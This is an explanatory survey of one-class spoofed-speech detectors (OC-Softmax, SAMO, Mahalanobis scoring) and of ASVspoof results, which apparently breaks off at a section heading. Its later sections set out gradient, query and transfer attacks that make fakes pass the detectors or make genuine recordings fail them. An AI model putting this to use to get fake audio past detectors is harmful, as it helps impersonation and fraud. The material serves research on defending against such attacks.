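# Adversarial attacks on one-class and embedding-based detectors of fake speech

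## How a detector draws a boundary around real speech

A voice spoofing detector estimates whether a recording of speech came from a living person or a machine. Engineers developed such detectors to protect automatic speaker verification, the technology that recognises people by voice, and now also use them to find fake recordings on social media. Recordings of living people are called bona fide speech, while spoofed speech comes from text-to-speech software, which turns writing into audio, or from voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another.

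One-class detectors represent real speech as a compact region in a mathematical space and reject any recording that falls outside it. A fake is accepted if it falls inside the region, either because the generator was good or because someone deliberately altered the recording to put it there. How easily this happens depends on how training shapes the region and how the detector measures closeness to it.

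In *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*, Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020) used one-class classification, an older approach to problems where the training data represent one class well and the other badly. It describes the well-represented class tightly and treats everything else as suspect. They argued that the more obvious design, a neural network trained on many recordings of bona fide and spoofed speech to tell them apart, assumes too much. A classifier is reliable on new data only if the new data resemble the training data. That is a reasonable hope for bona fide speech, given a large training set with many speakers, but it is hardly ever true for spoofed speech, because developers keep releasing new generators. The network learns the traces of the generators in its training set and may not detect speech from the next one.

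### From waveform to score

Four seconds of audio sampled 16,000 times per second is 64,000 numbers, too many to compare directly. Older detectors first reduce them to hand-designed features. Zhang and colleagues used linear frequency cepstral coefficients, 60 numbers that summarise the spectrum of a 20-millisecond slice of sound, computed every 10 milliseconds. A ResNet-18, a standard neural network design from image recognition, then turned the whole sequence into a single vector of 256 numbers, called the embedding.

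Most recent detectors replace the hand-designed features with a self-supervised encoder, a large network that has learned the regularities of speech from unlabelled audio. Two common ones are wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Kim, Jang and Kim (2024), in *One-Class Learning with Adaptive Centroid Shift for Audio Deepfake Detection*, started from XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and trained it further along with the rest of their detector. Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, used WavLM without further training. These encoders typically output 50 vectors per second, so four seconds of audio become 200 vectors, which a pooling step merges into one embedding. Niekurzak and colleagues took a plain average over time. Kim and colleagues used an average with learned weights and appended the weighted standard deviation,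 since traces of synthesis may sit in a few frames or spread across the whole utterance.

The detector then computes a score, a number that measures how close the embedding lies to bona fide speech, and accepts the recording if the score exceeds a threshold. The detector can wrongly reject bona fide speech or wrongly accept spoofed speech. Suppose a test set holds 100 bona fide recordings and 1,000 spoofed ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects 2 of the bona fide recordings and accepts 70 of the spoofed ones, so its false rejection rate is 2% and its false acceptance rate is 7%. At a stricter threshold of 0.6, it rejects 4 bona fide recordings and accepts 40 spoofed ones. Both rates are now 4%, and this shared value is the equal error rate (EER).

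The equal error rate (EER) makes it easy to compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. But calculating it requires the correct labels for the test set, whereas a deployed detector runs at a threshold fixed in advance. If that threshold were 0.5, a detector with an EER of 4% could still have a false acceptance rate of 7%.

### The OC-Softmax loss

A loss is the quantity that training makes small, and its form decides where the embeddings end up. The one that Zhang and colleagues proposed, one-class softmax or OC-Softmax, gives every recording a cost and averages the costs over a training batch. The cost of the $i$-th recording is

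$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}\ln\bigl(1+\exp[\alpha(m_0-c_i)]\bigr) & \text{for bona fide speech,}\\ \ln\bigl(1+\exp[\alpha(c_i-m_1)]\bigr) & \text{for spoofed speech,}\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\hat{w}_0\cdot\hat{x}_i.$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the embedding of the recording, rescaled to length 1. The vector $\hat{w}_0$ is the centre, the direction around which training gathers bona fide speech. It also has length 1, so the dot product $c_i$ of the two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss increases as this cosine falls for a bona fide recording or rises for a spoofed one. Training aims for a cosine above the margin $m_0=0.9$ for bona fide speech and below the margin $m_1=0.2$ for spoofed speech. The scale factor $\alpha=20$ sets how steeply the loss climbs when a recording misses its margin.

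A bona fide recording with a cosine of 0.95 to the centre is past its margin and has a loss of about 0.3. At a cosine of 0.5, its loss is about 8, and training pulls it strongly towards the centre. A spoofed recording at 0.5 has a loss of about 6, and training pushes it away. Once the spoofed recording is at a right angle to the centre, with a cosine of 0, its loss is only 0.02, and moving it further away would reduce the loss very little.

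The margins mean that bona fide speech should lie within about 26 degrees of the centre and spoofed speech more than about 78 degrees from it. In 256 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the spoofed zone covers nearly the whole sphere of possible embeddings and the bona fide zone is a tiny cap on it.

This asymmetry distinguishes OC-Softmax from the two-class losses. Ordinary Softmax learns one weight vector per class and sets no margin. AM-Softmax (additive margin softmax) applies the same margin to both classes, so spoofed speech also forms a tight cluster, on the opposite side from bona fide speech. Zhang and colleagues expected that cluster to overfit to known fakes. OC-Softmax leaves spoofed speech scattered. After training, a recording's score is its cosine with $\hat{w}_0$. The margins are not used in scoring, and the operator still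 has to choose a threshold.

The test used data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in spoofing detection. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the third edition, which drew 63 research teams and had two scenarios. Physical access used recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, and logical access used synthetic and converted speech. The logical access training set holds 2,580 bona fide recordings and 22,800 spoofed ones from six generators. The evaluation set holds 7,355 bona fide recordings and 63,882 spoofed ones from thirteen other attacks, two of which reuse algorithms from the training set with different data.

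With the same features and network, all three losses did well on the six known generators, with EERs of 0.35% for Softmax, 0.43% for AM-Softmax and 0.20% for OC-Softmax. On the evaluation set, which contained new fakes, the EERs were 4.69%, 3.26% and 2.19%. The two-class Softmax network's EER had risen more than tenfold, as predicted, and OC-Softmax cut that error by about half. On most individual attacks, all three losses had EERs near or below 1%, and AM-Softmax was slightly better than OC-Softmax on several. The largest difference came from one hard attack, A17, where the EER was 23.48% with Softmax, 13.45% with AM-Softmax and 9.22% with OC-Softmax.

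### Other shapes for the region

A single centre may be too simple a model of human speech. In *SAMO*, Ding, Zhang and Duan (2022) observed that recordings of different speakers form separate clusters, and that forcing these into one cluster may also take in fakes that lie between them. Their method gives each of the 20 training speakers a centre, which is the average of that speaker's bona fide embeddings and is updated every three passes through the data. Training pulls bona fide speech towards its own speaker's centre and pushes spoofed speech away from the nearest centre. At test time, the score is the cosine similarity to the nearest centre or, if the system already holds genuine recordings of the claimed speaker, to their average. With the AASIST network, on the part of the 2019 evaluation set suited to this comparison, Softmax averaged 1.74%, OC-Softmax 1.25% and SAMO 1.09% over three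 training runs, so SAMO improved only slightly on a single centre.

*QAMO* (Truong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses several centres, but groups recordings by sound quality instead of by speaker. An automatic rater estimates how natural each training recording sounds, and high-quality and low-quality speech each get their own centre.

Kim and colleagues worried about a different weakness. In OC-Softmax the centre is a trainable vector, so spoofed recordings help to decide where it ends up. Adaptive centroid shift computes it from bona fide speech alone, as a running average:

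$$C_{i+1}=\frac{nC_i+sE_{i+1}}{n+s}.$$

$C_i$ is the centre after $i$ batches, $n$ is the number of bona fide recordings seen so far, $s$ is the number in the new batch, and $E_{i+1}$ is their average embedding. The loss still pushes spoofed speech away from the centre. On the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set, which includes compressed audio and speech from more than 100 generators, this method reached an EER of 2.19% (coincidentally the same as OC-Softmax on the easier 2019 set). With the same encoder, OC-Softmax reached 2.48% and weighted cross-entropy, the usual two-class loss, reached 3.14%. A centre fixed at random gave 3.13%, about the same as the two-class loss, so the position of the centre seems to matter.

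These methods all train on spoofed speech, but other detectors fit the region only to bona fide speech, using embeddings a network has already produced. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bona fide embeddings and lets a small, preset fraction of them fall outside. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to embeddings from their ResNet, following an earlier design whose network had learned from both classes. The EER was 4.44%, barely below the 4.69% of plain Softmax. A tight boundary seems to help little if the network that produced the embeddings was trained to separate two classes.

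Nearest-neighbour scoring measures the distance from a new embedding to the closest stored bona fide embeddings, without drawing a boundary. *Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models* (2024) uses a similar method to check a recording attributed to a known person, such as a politician who disputes it, against genuine recordings of that person. More reference recordings do not always help, because one in a large collection may lie close to the fake by chance.

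Mahalanobis distance treats bona fide speech as a cloud with a shape. If $\mu$ is the average bona fide embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how far the embeddings spread in each direction, the distance of an embedding $z$ is

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

A detector can measure how far a recording is from typical bona fide speech by scaling the distance in each direction by the standard deviation of bona fide speech. A step of length 2 then counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 2, and as 4 where it is 0.5. A recording at a large distance is suspect. *DIN-CTS* (2025) scores recordings this way, using a Gaussian fitted to bona fide speech in the third stage of training.

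Niekurzak and colleagues compared these scorers using a frozen WavLM encoder and 2,580 bona fide recordings, with no spoofed speech at any stage of fitting. Mahalanobis distance had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.45% on the 2019 evaluation set, which rose to 12.40% when the embeddings were compressed to 128 dimensions. On the same compressed embeddings, a one-class support vector machine had an EER of 15.52% and five nearest neighbours had 21.35%. A detector with the same encoder and an OC-Softmax loss, trained on both bona fide and spoofed speech, had an EER of 7.86%.

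| Detector | What represents bona fide speech | Use of spoofed speech in training |
|---|---|---|
| OC-Softmax | One learned direction | Shapes the embeddings and moves the centre |
| SAMO | One centre per training speaker | Shapes the embeddings |
| QAMO | One centre per level of sound quality | Shapes the embeddings |
| Adaptive centroid shift | Running average of bona fide embeddings | Shapes the embeddings |
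| One-class support vector machine on a two-class network | Fitted boundary | Shapes the embeddings, has no part in the boundary |
| Distance scoring on frozen WavLM | Gaussian cloud, stored recordings or boundary | None |

The name "one-class" is disputed. Niekurzak and colleagues classify OC-Softmax as supervised because its loss uses spoof labels. It is usually called one-class because it scores a recording by its closeness to bona fide speech, regardless of what data it was trained on.

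### Where one-class losses now stand

The fairest recent comparison comes from Truong and colleagues, who trained two networks on top of XLS-R with weighted cross-entropy, OC-Softmax and QAMO losses and tested them on four data sets. Under identical settings, OC-Softmax beat cross-entropy in seven of the eight combinations of network and data set. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake celebrity speech, one network had an error rate of 7.13% with cross-entropy, 6.72% with OC-Softmax and 5.21% with QAMO. The exception was the 2021 logical access set, where the same network had an error rate of 1.37% with cross-entropy, 1.75% with OC-Softmax and 2.53% with QAMO.

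However, Truong and colleagues had changed how they added noise to the training data, and several of their cross-entropy results were worse than those already published for the same networks. OC-Softmax has a lower EER than the published figures in only four of the eight comparisons. The choice of training noise can evidently change the EER as much as the choice of loss.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the most recent edition of the challenge, is a harder test. It replaced studio recordings of about 100 speakers with recordings that nearly 2,000 volunteers made on varied equipment. Its 32 attacks are split without overlap into eight for training, eight for development and sixteen for evaluation. The builders of the development and evaluation fakes could tune them against stand-in detectors, and some of the evaluation fakes have an added adversarial filter. The evaluation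 audio is either uncompressed or compressed with one of eleven settings. Teams could train only on the supplied data in the closed condition, but could add other data and pre-trained encoders in the open condition. The baselines, two established two-class networks called AASIST and RawNet2, had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%. The best entries reached 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one, where most of the strong systems used self-supervised encoders.

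In *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) paired two one-class losses, OC-Softmax and SAMO, with a network called HM-Conformer. On the subset of evaluation data used to give teams feedback during the challenge, their best OC-Softmax system had an EER of 24.88% and their best SAMO system 17.07%. AASIST with ordinary Softmax had an EER of 12.28% after they lengthened its input from four seconds to ten, the length the one-class systems also used. With a wav2vec encoder in front, the Softmax system again had a lower EER than the one-class system, 12.33% compared with 16.34%. The networks differed as well as the losses, so the one-class losses may not be the cause of the higher error rates, but these results don't show the advantage seen on the 2019 data.

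Scores on ASVspoof 5 have improved much since. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60% overall and 0.48% to 7.74% on individual attacks. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's account of its own detector, cites leaderboard results between 0.38% and 0.79% for four commercial rivals. Vendors need not follow the challenge's limits on training data, so their results are weak evidence of which loss is best.

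The case for learning from bona fide speech alone is stronger when the fakes are unlike anything in the training set. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Andrade Weber (2026) trained a network on bona fide recordings to predict each frame's vector from the frames before it, and used the prediction error as the score. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes from social media, this method had an equal error rate (EER) of 30.35%, against 35.41% for a version with an added classifier trained on spoofed speech. On ASVspoof 2021, the version with the classifier did better, with an EER of 0.75% against 1.88%. Scoring by plain distance to a bona fide centre gave 0.98% on ASVspoof 2021 but 52.52% on the social media set, which is no better than guessing. All three methods used an encoder that had been further trained with 18,000 hours of synthetic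 speech, including fakes from ASVspoof 2021, so none of them relied on bona fide speech alone.

A detector with a low EER can also have a useless threshold. The winning open entry in ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 2.59%, yet it accepted every spoofed recording at the threshold the organisers had prescribed, because its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above that threshold. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but not the problem that Niekurzak and colleagues found. They set the threshold for their Mahalanobis detector to reject 1% of bona fide speech in the 2019 development data. On the 2021 deepfake set, the same threshold rejected 20% of bona fide speech and still accepted 25% of the fakes. When they adjusted it to reject only 1% of bona fide speech again, the detector caught only about 1.5% of the fakes.

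## Unseen fakes, everyday processing and deliberate perturbations

Researchers use "robustness" for three different abilities of a detector. The first is catching fakes from a generator that was absent from the training data. The second is staying accurate after ordinary processing, such as phone transmission, compression or the addition of background noise. The third is withstanding perturbations, which are changes someone has chosen to cause an error. A detector can have any of these abilities without the others.

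The OC-Softmax detector works well on new generators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems*, measured an EER of 2.29% on the 2019 evaluation set. When they passed the same recordings, real and fake, through simulations of twelve recording devices, the EER rose to 40.46% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The EERs of two two-class networks also rose, from 3.25% to 27.75% and from 5.23% to 48.78%, so one-class training was not the cause. Adding audio from ten of the devices to the training data reversed most of the increase. On the two devices left out, the one-class detector's EER fell from 54.98% to 3.58% and from 49.17% to 4.41%.

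Phone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, had a milder effect in Arora, Arora and Rathore's *Impact of Channel Variation on One-Class Learning for Speech Spoof Detection* (2021). They raised an OC-Softmax detector's EER from 1.23% to 4.34% on full-length recordings, and from 13.54% to 26.65% on one-second clips. With training on processed clips, lowering the margin for bona fide speech from 0.9 to 0.5 (and the other margin from 0.3 to 0.2) reduced the EER from 21.70% to 19.88%. A very tight region around bona fide speech may therefore slightly worsen detection on phone audio.

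A detector that withstands processing can still fail on unfamiliar fakes. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) compared CLAD, a detector trained to ignore audio manipulations, with XLS-R-SLS, an ordinary two-class detector. Under heavy compression of the 2019 data, CLAD had the lower EER, 4.09% against 7.33%. On the unfamiliar fakes of In-the-Wild, without added compression, CLAD's EER was 36.35%, against 7.46% for XLS-R-SLS.

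Deliberate perturbations can reverse a ranking too. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested TruMix, their detector of synthetic speech and synthetic background sound, against a two-class speech detector called Nes2Net-X in *MixedTruth*. Neither is a one-class detector. After ordinary edits such as reverberation and compression, TruMix missed 6.72% of the fakes on average and Nes2Net-X missed 29.33%. Against perturbations computed with full knowledge of each detector, TruMix failed on 95.38% and Nes2Net-X on 61.73%. The attack on TruMix had to produce one particular class out of eight, while the attack on Nes2Net-X only needed the verdict "real", but this difference should have favoured TruMix, so it does not explain the reversal. Outside audio, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) had already concluded that robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent,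 in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*

### The attacker's problem

Let $x$ be a spoofed recording, written as a list of samples between −1 and 1, and let $s(x)$ be its score: the cosine to the centre for OC-Softmax, or minus the distance for a detector that measures distance. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$s(x+\delta)>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

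where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest perturbation allowed.

The attacker only has to move a fake's embedding past the acceptance threshold, which can be farther from the centre than the zone where training tries to put bona fide speech. With a threshold of 0.5, an OC-Softmax detector accepts every embedding within 60 degrees of the centre. A fake with a cosine of 0.2 lies at about 78 degrees, so the perturbation has to turn its embedding about 18 degrees towards the centre. How much the waveform must change to do this depends on the network.

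The fast gradient sign method tries to do it in one step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x s(x)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x s(x)$ lists how fast the score changes with each sample. The method moves every sample by the full budget in the direction that raises the score. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives the usual form for two-class detectors, in which the attacker raises the classification loss instead.

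Such a small step can work because a recording has so many samples. Suppose the score changes by 0.01 per unit of change in each of 64,000 samples. Moving one sample by 0.001 changes the score by only 0.00001, but if all the changes push the score the same way, the total is 0.64. With random noise of the same size, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.0025, some 250 times smaller. Real scores are close to linear only over small changes, so these numbers are a rough guide, but they show how a detector can tolerate noise and still fail against a computed perturbation that is no louder.

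Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x s(x+\delta_t)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ brings the perturbation back within budget whenever a step exceeds it. If the budget limits the change to each sample, $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ clips each change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Recomputing the gradient at each step usually makes the attack stronger than a single step.

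The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, without fixing a budget in advance. Adapted to a one-class score, its objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\bigl(\tau-s(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the score rises, until the score exceeds the threshold by $\kappa$, a safety margin that the attacker chooses. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker tries several values for it. An evaluator can then compare the size of the resulting perturbation with any budget.

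### What the attacker knows

All three formulas need the gradient, which is available only in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights. An attacker without them may still be able to submit recordings and see the detector's outputs.

If the detector returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes and seeing how the score moves, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes. The attacker can also try random changes and keep those that help. A decision-only attack uses just the verdict, "real" or "fake". According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong attacks that use scores can succeed after a few dozen queries, while decision-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the upper range for decision-only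 attacks at tens of thousands. These figures do not come from speech detectors, but they suggest that attackers need fewer queries when a service displays its scores. For this reason, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets two limits for the attacker, one on the size of the perturbation and one on the number of queries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute detector, without using the target's outputs, and hopes that it also works on the target. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports a related test, in which the company's detector caught at least 99.9% of the ASVspoof 5 fakes made with each of two adversarial filters. Those filters came with the data set, so the result does not show how the detector would perform against a filter tuned to it.

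Zheng and colleagues attacked TruMix at three of these levels of access. They counted a fake as usable only if it was assigned to the intended class, kept more than 80% word accuracy in an automatic transcript, still resembled the speaker and had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 decibels.

| Attack on TruMix | Limit | Reached the intended class | Usable as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, projected gradient descent | Change of 0.002 per sample, 20 steps | 95.38% | 26.63% |
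| Decision-only | 5,000 queries | 99.80% | 9.75% |
| Transfer from a WavLM detector | Change of 0.002 per sample | 12.58% | 1.13% |

The decision-only attack almost always reached the intended class because it put no firm limit on the size of the perturbation. After 100 queries, every recording had reached that class, but only 0.13% of the results were usable. More queries mainly made the perturbation quieter. For synthetic speech without background sound, the case closest to ordinary spoofing, only 0.50% of the results were usable even after 5,000 queries. The transfer attack also did badly, although the substitute model was trained on the same data as TruMix.

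The low white-box figure in the last column is less reassuring. Average word accuracy was already down to 61.36% at a quarter of the budget in the table, and raising that smaller budget eightfold lowered it only to 54.99%. The background sound was probably causing transcription errors anyway. If so, the test rejected many fakes that a listener would have understood.

An attacker who controls the speech generator may not need to perturb its output. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes fine-tuning the vocoder, the component that produces the waveform, so that its output fools a detector. Because there is no unaltered recording to compare with, a limit on the perturbation $\delta$ has no meaning. The defender faces both a new generator and a deliberate attack.

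### How large is a small change?

The budget depends on how one measures the perturbation. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single sample, and the Euclidean norm adds up the changes across the whole recording:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the perturbation with the speech, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

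At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 decibels, the speech has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 40 decibels it has a hundred times. If an attack moves every sample by 0.001, the SNR is 34 decibels for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, but only 14 decibels for speech with a tenth of that amplitude. The same maximum-norm budget can therefore allow a perturbation that is hard to hear in one recording and easy to hear in another. Published budgets vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* uses values from 0.001 to 0.2 for the fast gradient sign method. On a scale from −1 to 1, moving every sample by 0.2 would usually make the perturbation louder than the speech.

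None of these numbers measures what a person can hear. Reversing the sign of every sample gives a very poor SNR of about −6 decibels, yet the recording normally sounds the same. Changing one sample by 0.5 in four seconds of speech can leave an SNR of 28 decibels and produce an obvious click. Loud sounds also mask quieter ones close to them in pitch and time, so a perturbation that is inaudible during a vowel may be audible in a pause. The SNR averages over the whole recording and misses this difference, whereas listening tests measure audibility directly.

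Some attackers may not mind if the change is audible. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeePen* that background music does not make a recording less believable, and that noise may even support a story about a hidden microphone. Limiting attacks to small perturbations is still useful for comparing detectors under equal conditions, but it leaves out many attacks that would work in practice.

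### Pushing real speech out

An attacker may also want a detector to reject a genuine recording, perhaps to discredit evidence or to flood a review team with false alarms. The problem is the same except that $x$ is bona fide speech and the inequality is reversed, so the attacker wants $s(x+\delta)$ to fall below the threshold.

The geometry of OC-Softmax suggests that crude changes can make real speech look fake more easily than they can make fake speech look real. A random change to an embedding is nearly perpendicular to the centre, so it lowers the cosine of a real recording near the centre but hardly affects a fake already at a right angle to it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested their one-class detector on two other data sets. Most fakes kept their low scores, while the scores of real speech dropped, and the EER rose to 26.30% and 41.66%.

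Two-class detectors have the same weakness, as *DeePen* shows. Müller, Kawa and colleagues applied 17 edits, including echo, added music, filtering and changes of pitch or speed, to real and fake speech. They tested six open two-class detectors and three commercial systems of undisclosed design. The edits do not use gradients, and the team chose them without examining the detectors' internals. Ranjan, Vatsa and Singh (2023), in *Uncovering the Deceptions*, call such edits signal-processing attacks, as opposed to optimisation-based ones.

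The strongest open detector, built on wav2vec 2.0, correctly identified all the unedited real speech from the 2019 data as real. After the speed was changed, it identified only 3% of real speech correctly, while still catching 99% of the fakes. The same edit cut one commercial system's accuracy on real speech from 100% to 14%. Other edits made the open RawNet2 detector miss more fakes. Removing low frequencies cut the share it caught from 93% to 18%, and inserting silence cut it to 44%.

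Retraining the wav2vec detector on all 17 edits raised its mean accuracy from 82.0% to 94.9%, with almost no loss on unedited speech. Retraining on only nine of the edits raised it to 94.6%, so a defender may not need to anticipate every one. Accuracy on speech with altered speed was still only 84.5%.

Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, automated this kind of test at Resemble AI, which sells a detector. Their software applies chains of ordinary edits to recordings and discards any result whose automatic transcript has a word error rate of 15% or more, or whose voice no longer resembles the speaker. It submits the rest to the company's detector and extends the chains that change the score most. The reported run used four real and four fake recordings, with chains of two or three edits. Of 17,405 edited recordings, 4,847 passed both checks.

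The hundred largest score changes all came from real speech. The most effective two-step chain of edits moved a genuine recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a confident "real" into a confident "fake". Edits also reinforced one another. In one chain, automatic volume adjustment moved the score by 0.13, and the MP3 compression that followed added 0.51, the largest change MP3 compression caused in the run.

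False alarms were clearly this detector's main weakness in the test. But eight recordings are too few to tell how often they would occur in use, and the ranking does not show how many fakes further down the list changed verdict. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed also do not say whether the detector is one-class. They suspect that it mistakes damaged speech for the glitches of older speech generators. The detector in the benchmark *AUDDT* (2025) similarly labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after neural speech enhancement, which is meant to improve them.

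Watermarking is a subtler form of processing that hides a signal in audio to identify its source, and designers try to make that signal inaudible. In *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors, none described as one-class, on audio watermarked with WavMark at an SNR of 38.55 decibels. The EER of a wav2vec-based detector rose from 2.86% to 29.33% on the ASVspoof 2021 logical access set, but barely changed on ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild.

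The 2021 results are oddly uniform. Seven different networks started between 2.17% and 11.46% and ended between 29.33% and 30.83%. The watermark moved the embeddings of fake speech most in the wav2vec-based detector and those of real speech most in AASIST, yet both detectors ended near 30%. The cause may be something in how that data set was prepared rather than a weakness shared by all seven networks.

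Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, tested a different watermark, PerTh, and found that it had little effect on an AASIST detector trained on clean speech. When they instead trained the detector with the watermark on every fake and on no real speech, it learned to treat the watermark as a sign of forgery. Adding the watermark to real recordings then made it reject 58% of them, compared with 0.3% for the detector trained on clean speech.

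A detector can accidentally learn to treat a watermark as a sign of fake speech, because some speech generators watermark everything they produce. A commercial detector whose training data included such speech wrongly flagged 4 of 100 real recordings, and 13 after Müller and Debus added the PerTh watermark to them. It caught nearly all fakes with or without the watermark. When Müller and Debus trained their own detector with the watermark on half of the real and half of the fake recordings, watermarking real speech changed its false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

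## Does a compact region of real speech make evasion harder?

A detector seems hard to fool if it accepts only the small region of the embedding space that real speech occupies. Training keeps fakes a margin away from that region, so an attacker has to move a fake's embedding a long way to get it inside, which should take a large change to the recording. Zhang and colleagues did not make this argument or test OC-Softmax against perturbations.

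A compact region of real speech does much less to stop an attacker who has the gradient than one who tries embeddings at random. With a threshold of 0.55, an OC-Softmax detector accepts embeddings within about 57 degrees of the centre. In 256 dimensions, fewer than one direction in $10^{20}$ lies that close, so a fake with a random embedding would practically never be accepted. But an attacker with the gradient can turn the embedding towards the centre step by step. A single centre even makes this simpler, because it is one fixed direction stored with the detector's weights.

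The margin in OC-Softmax does not put fakes farther from acceptance than two-class training does. A fake that the two-class AM-Softmax loss has placed opposite bona fide speech has to turn about 90 degrees to reach a boundary halfway between the classes. OC-Softmax stops pushing fakes away from the centre of bona fide speech at about a right angle, which leaves only 33 degrees to a cosine threshold of 0.55. These figures assume ideal training, and an unfamiliar fake may land somewhere else under either loss.

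### From embeddings back to waveforms

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that embeddings far apart come from waveforms far apart. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the score, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the recording, makes this premise precise. For any recording $x$ and perturbation $\delta$,

$$s(x+\delta)\le s(x)+L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The detector accepts the altered recording only if $s(x+\delta)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. A successful perturbation must therefore satisfy

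$$\|\delta\|_2>\frac{\tau-s(x)}{L}.$$

One-class training is meant to widen the gap between the fake's score and the threshold. The difficulty of evasion also depends on how steeply the network's output can change, because a steeper output can let a smaller change to the audio close that gap.

Take a fake with a score of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.55. The gap is 0.35, so the perturbation needs a Euclidean norm of more than $0.35/L$. Changing each of the 64,000 samples in a four-second clip by 0.005 gives a norm of $0.005\times\sqrt{64{,}000}\approx1.26$. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, that is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. The bound rules out such an attack only if $L$ is below about 0.28. Larger values of $L$ leave room for much quieter perturbations:

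| $L$ | Norm the perturbation must exceed | Same norm spread evenly, per sample | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.0049 | 20 dB |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.0014 | 31 dB |
| 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.00055 | 39 dB |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.00014 | 51 dB |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.000014 | 71 dB |

In the last row, the change per sample is smaller than one step of 16-bit audio, which is about 0.00003.

A wider gap strengthens the guarantee only if the slope grows by a smaller factor than the gap does. Suppose further training lowers the fake's score from 0.2 to 0. The gap rises from 0.35 to 0.55, so the embeddings look better separated. But if the constant also doubles, from $L$ to $2L$, the guaranteed distance falls from $0.35/L$ to $0.55/(2L) = 0.275/L$.

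Detecting very good fakes can require a larger $L$. If a real recording scores 0.9, a resynthesised copy scores 0.2, and their waveforms differ by a norm of 1.26, then $L$ is at least 0.7/1.26, or about 0.56. The bound then can't rule out a perturbation of that norm changing the score by 0.7. Adding the difference between the two waveforms to the copy would produce this change, because it restores the original. Most speech generators do not reproduce a waveform so closely, but a detector that catches the ones that do must have a score that changes steeply.

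The bound says nothing in the other direction, since a large $L$ does not prove that a quiet attack on a given fake exists. $L$ describes the steepest change anywhere, which may be nowhere near that fake. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) makes this point about images and uses the gradient at each image to compare their vulnerability. For small perturbations with a per-sample budget $\varepsilon$, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) derives the largest change in a network's loss, and the same formula holds for a smooth score:

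$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_1 .$$

The norm on the right is the sum of the absolute slopes over all samples. With a slope of 0.01 in each of 64,000 samples, as in the earlier example, the sum is 640, and a budget of about 0.00055 is enough to close a gap of 0.35. The Euclidean norm of the same gradient is only 2.5.

### Why ordinary training leaves the slope free

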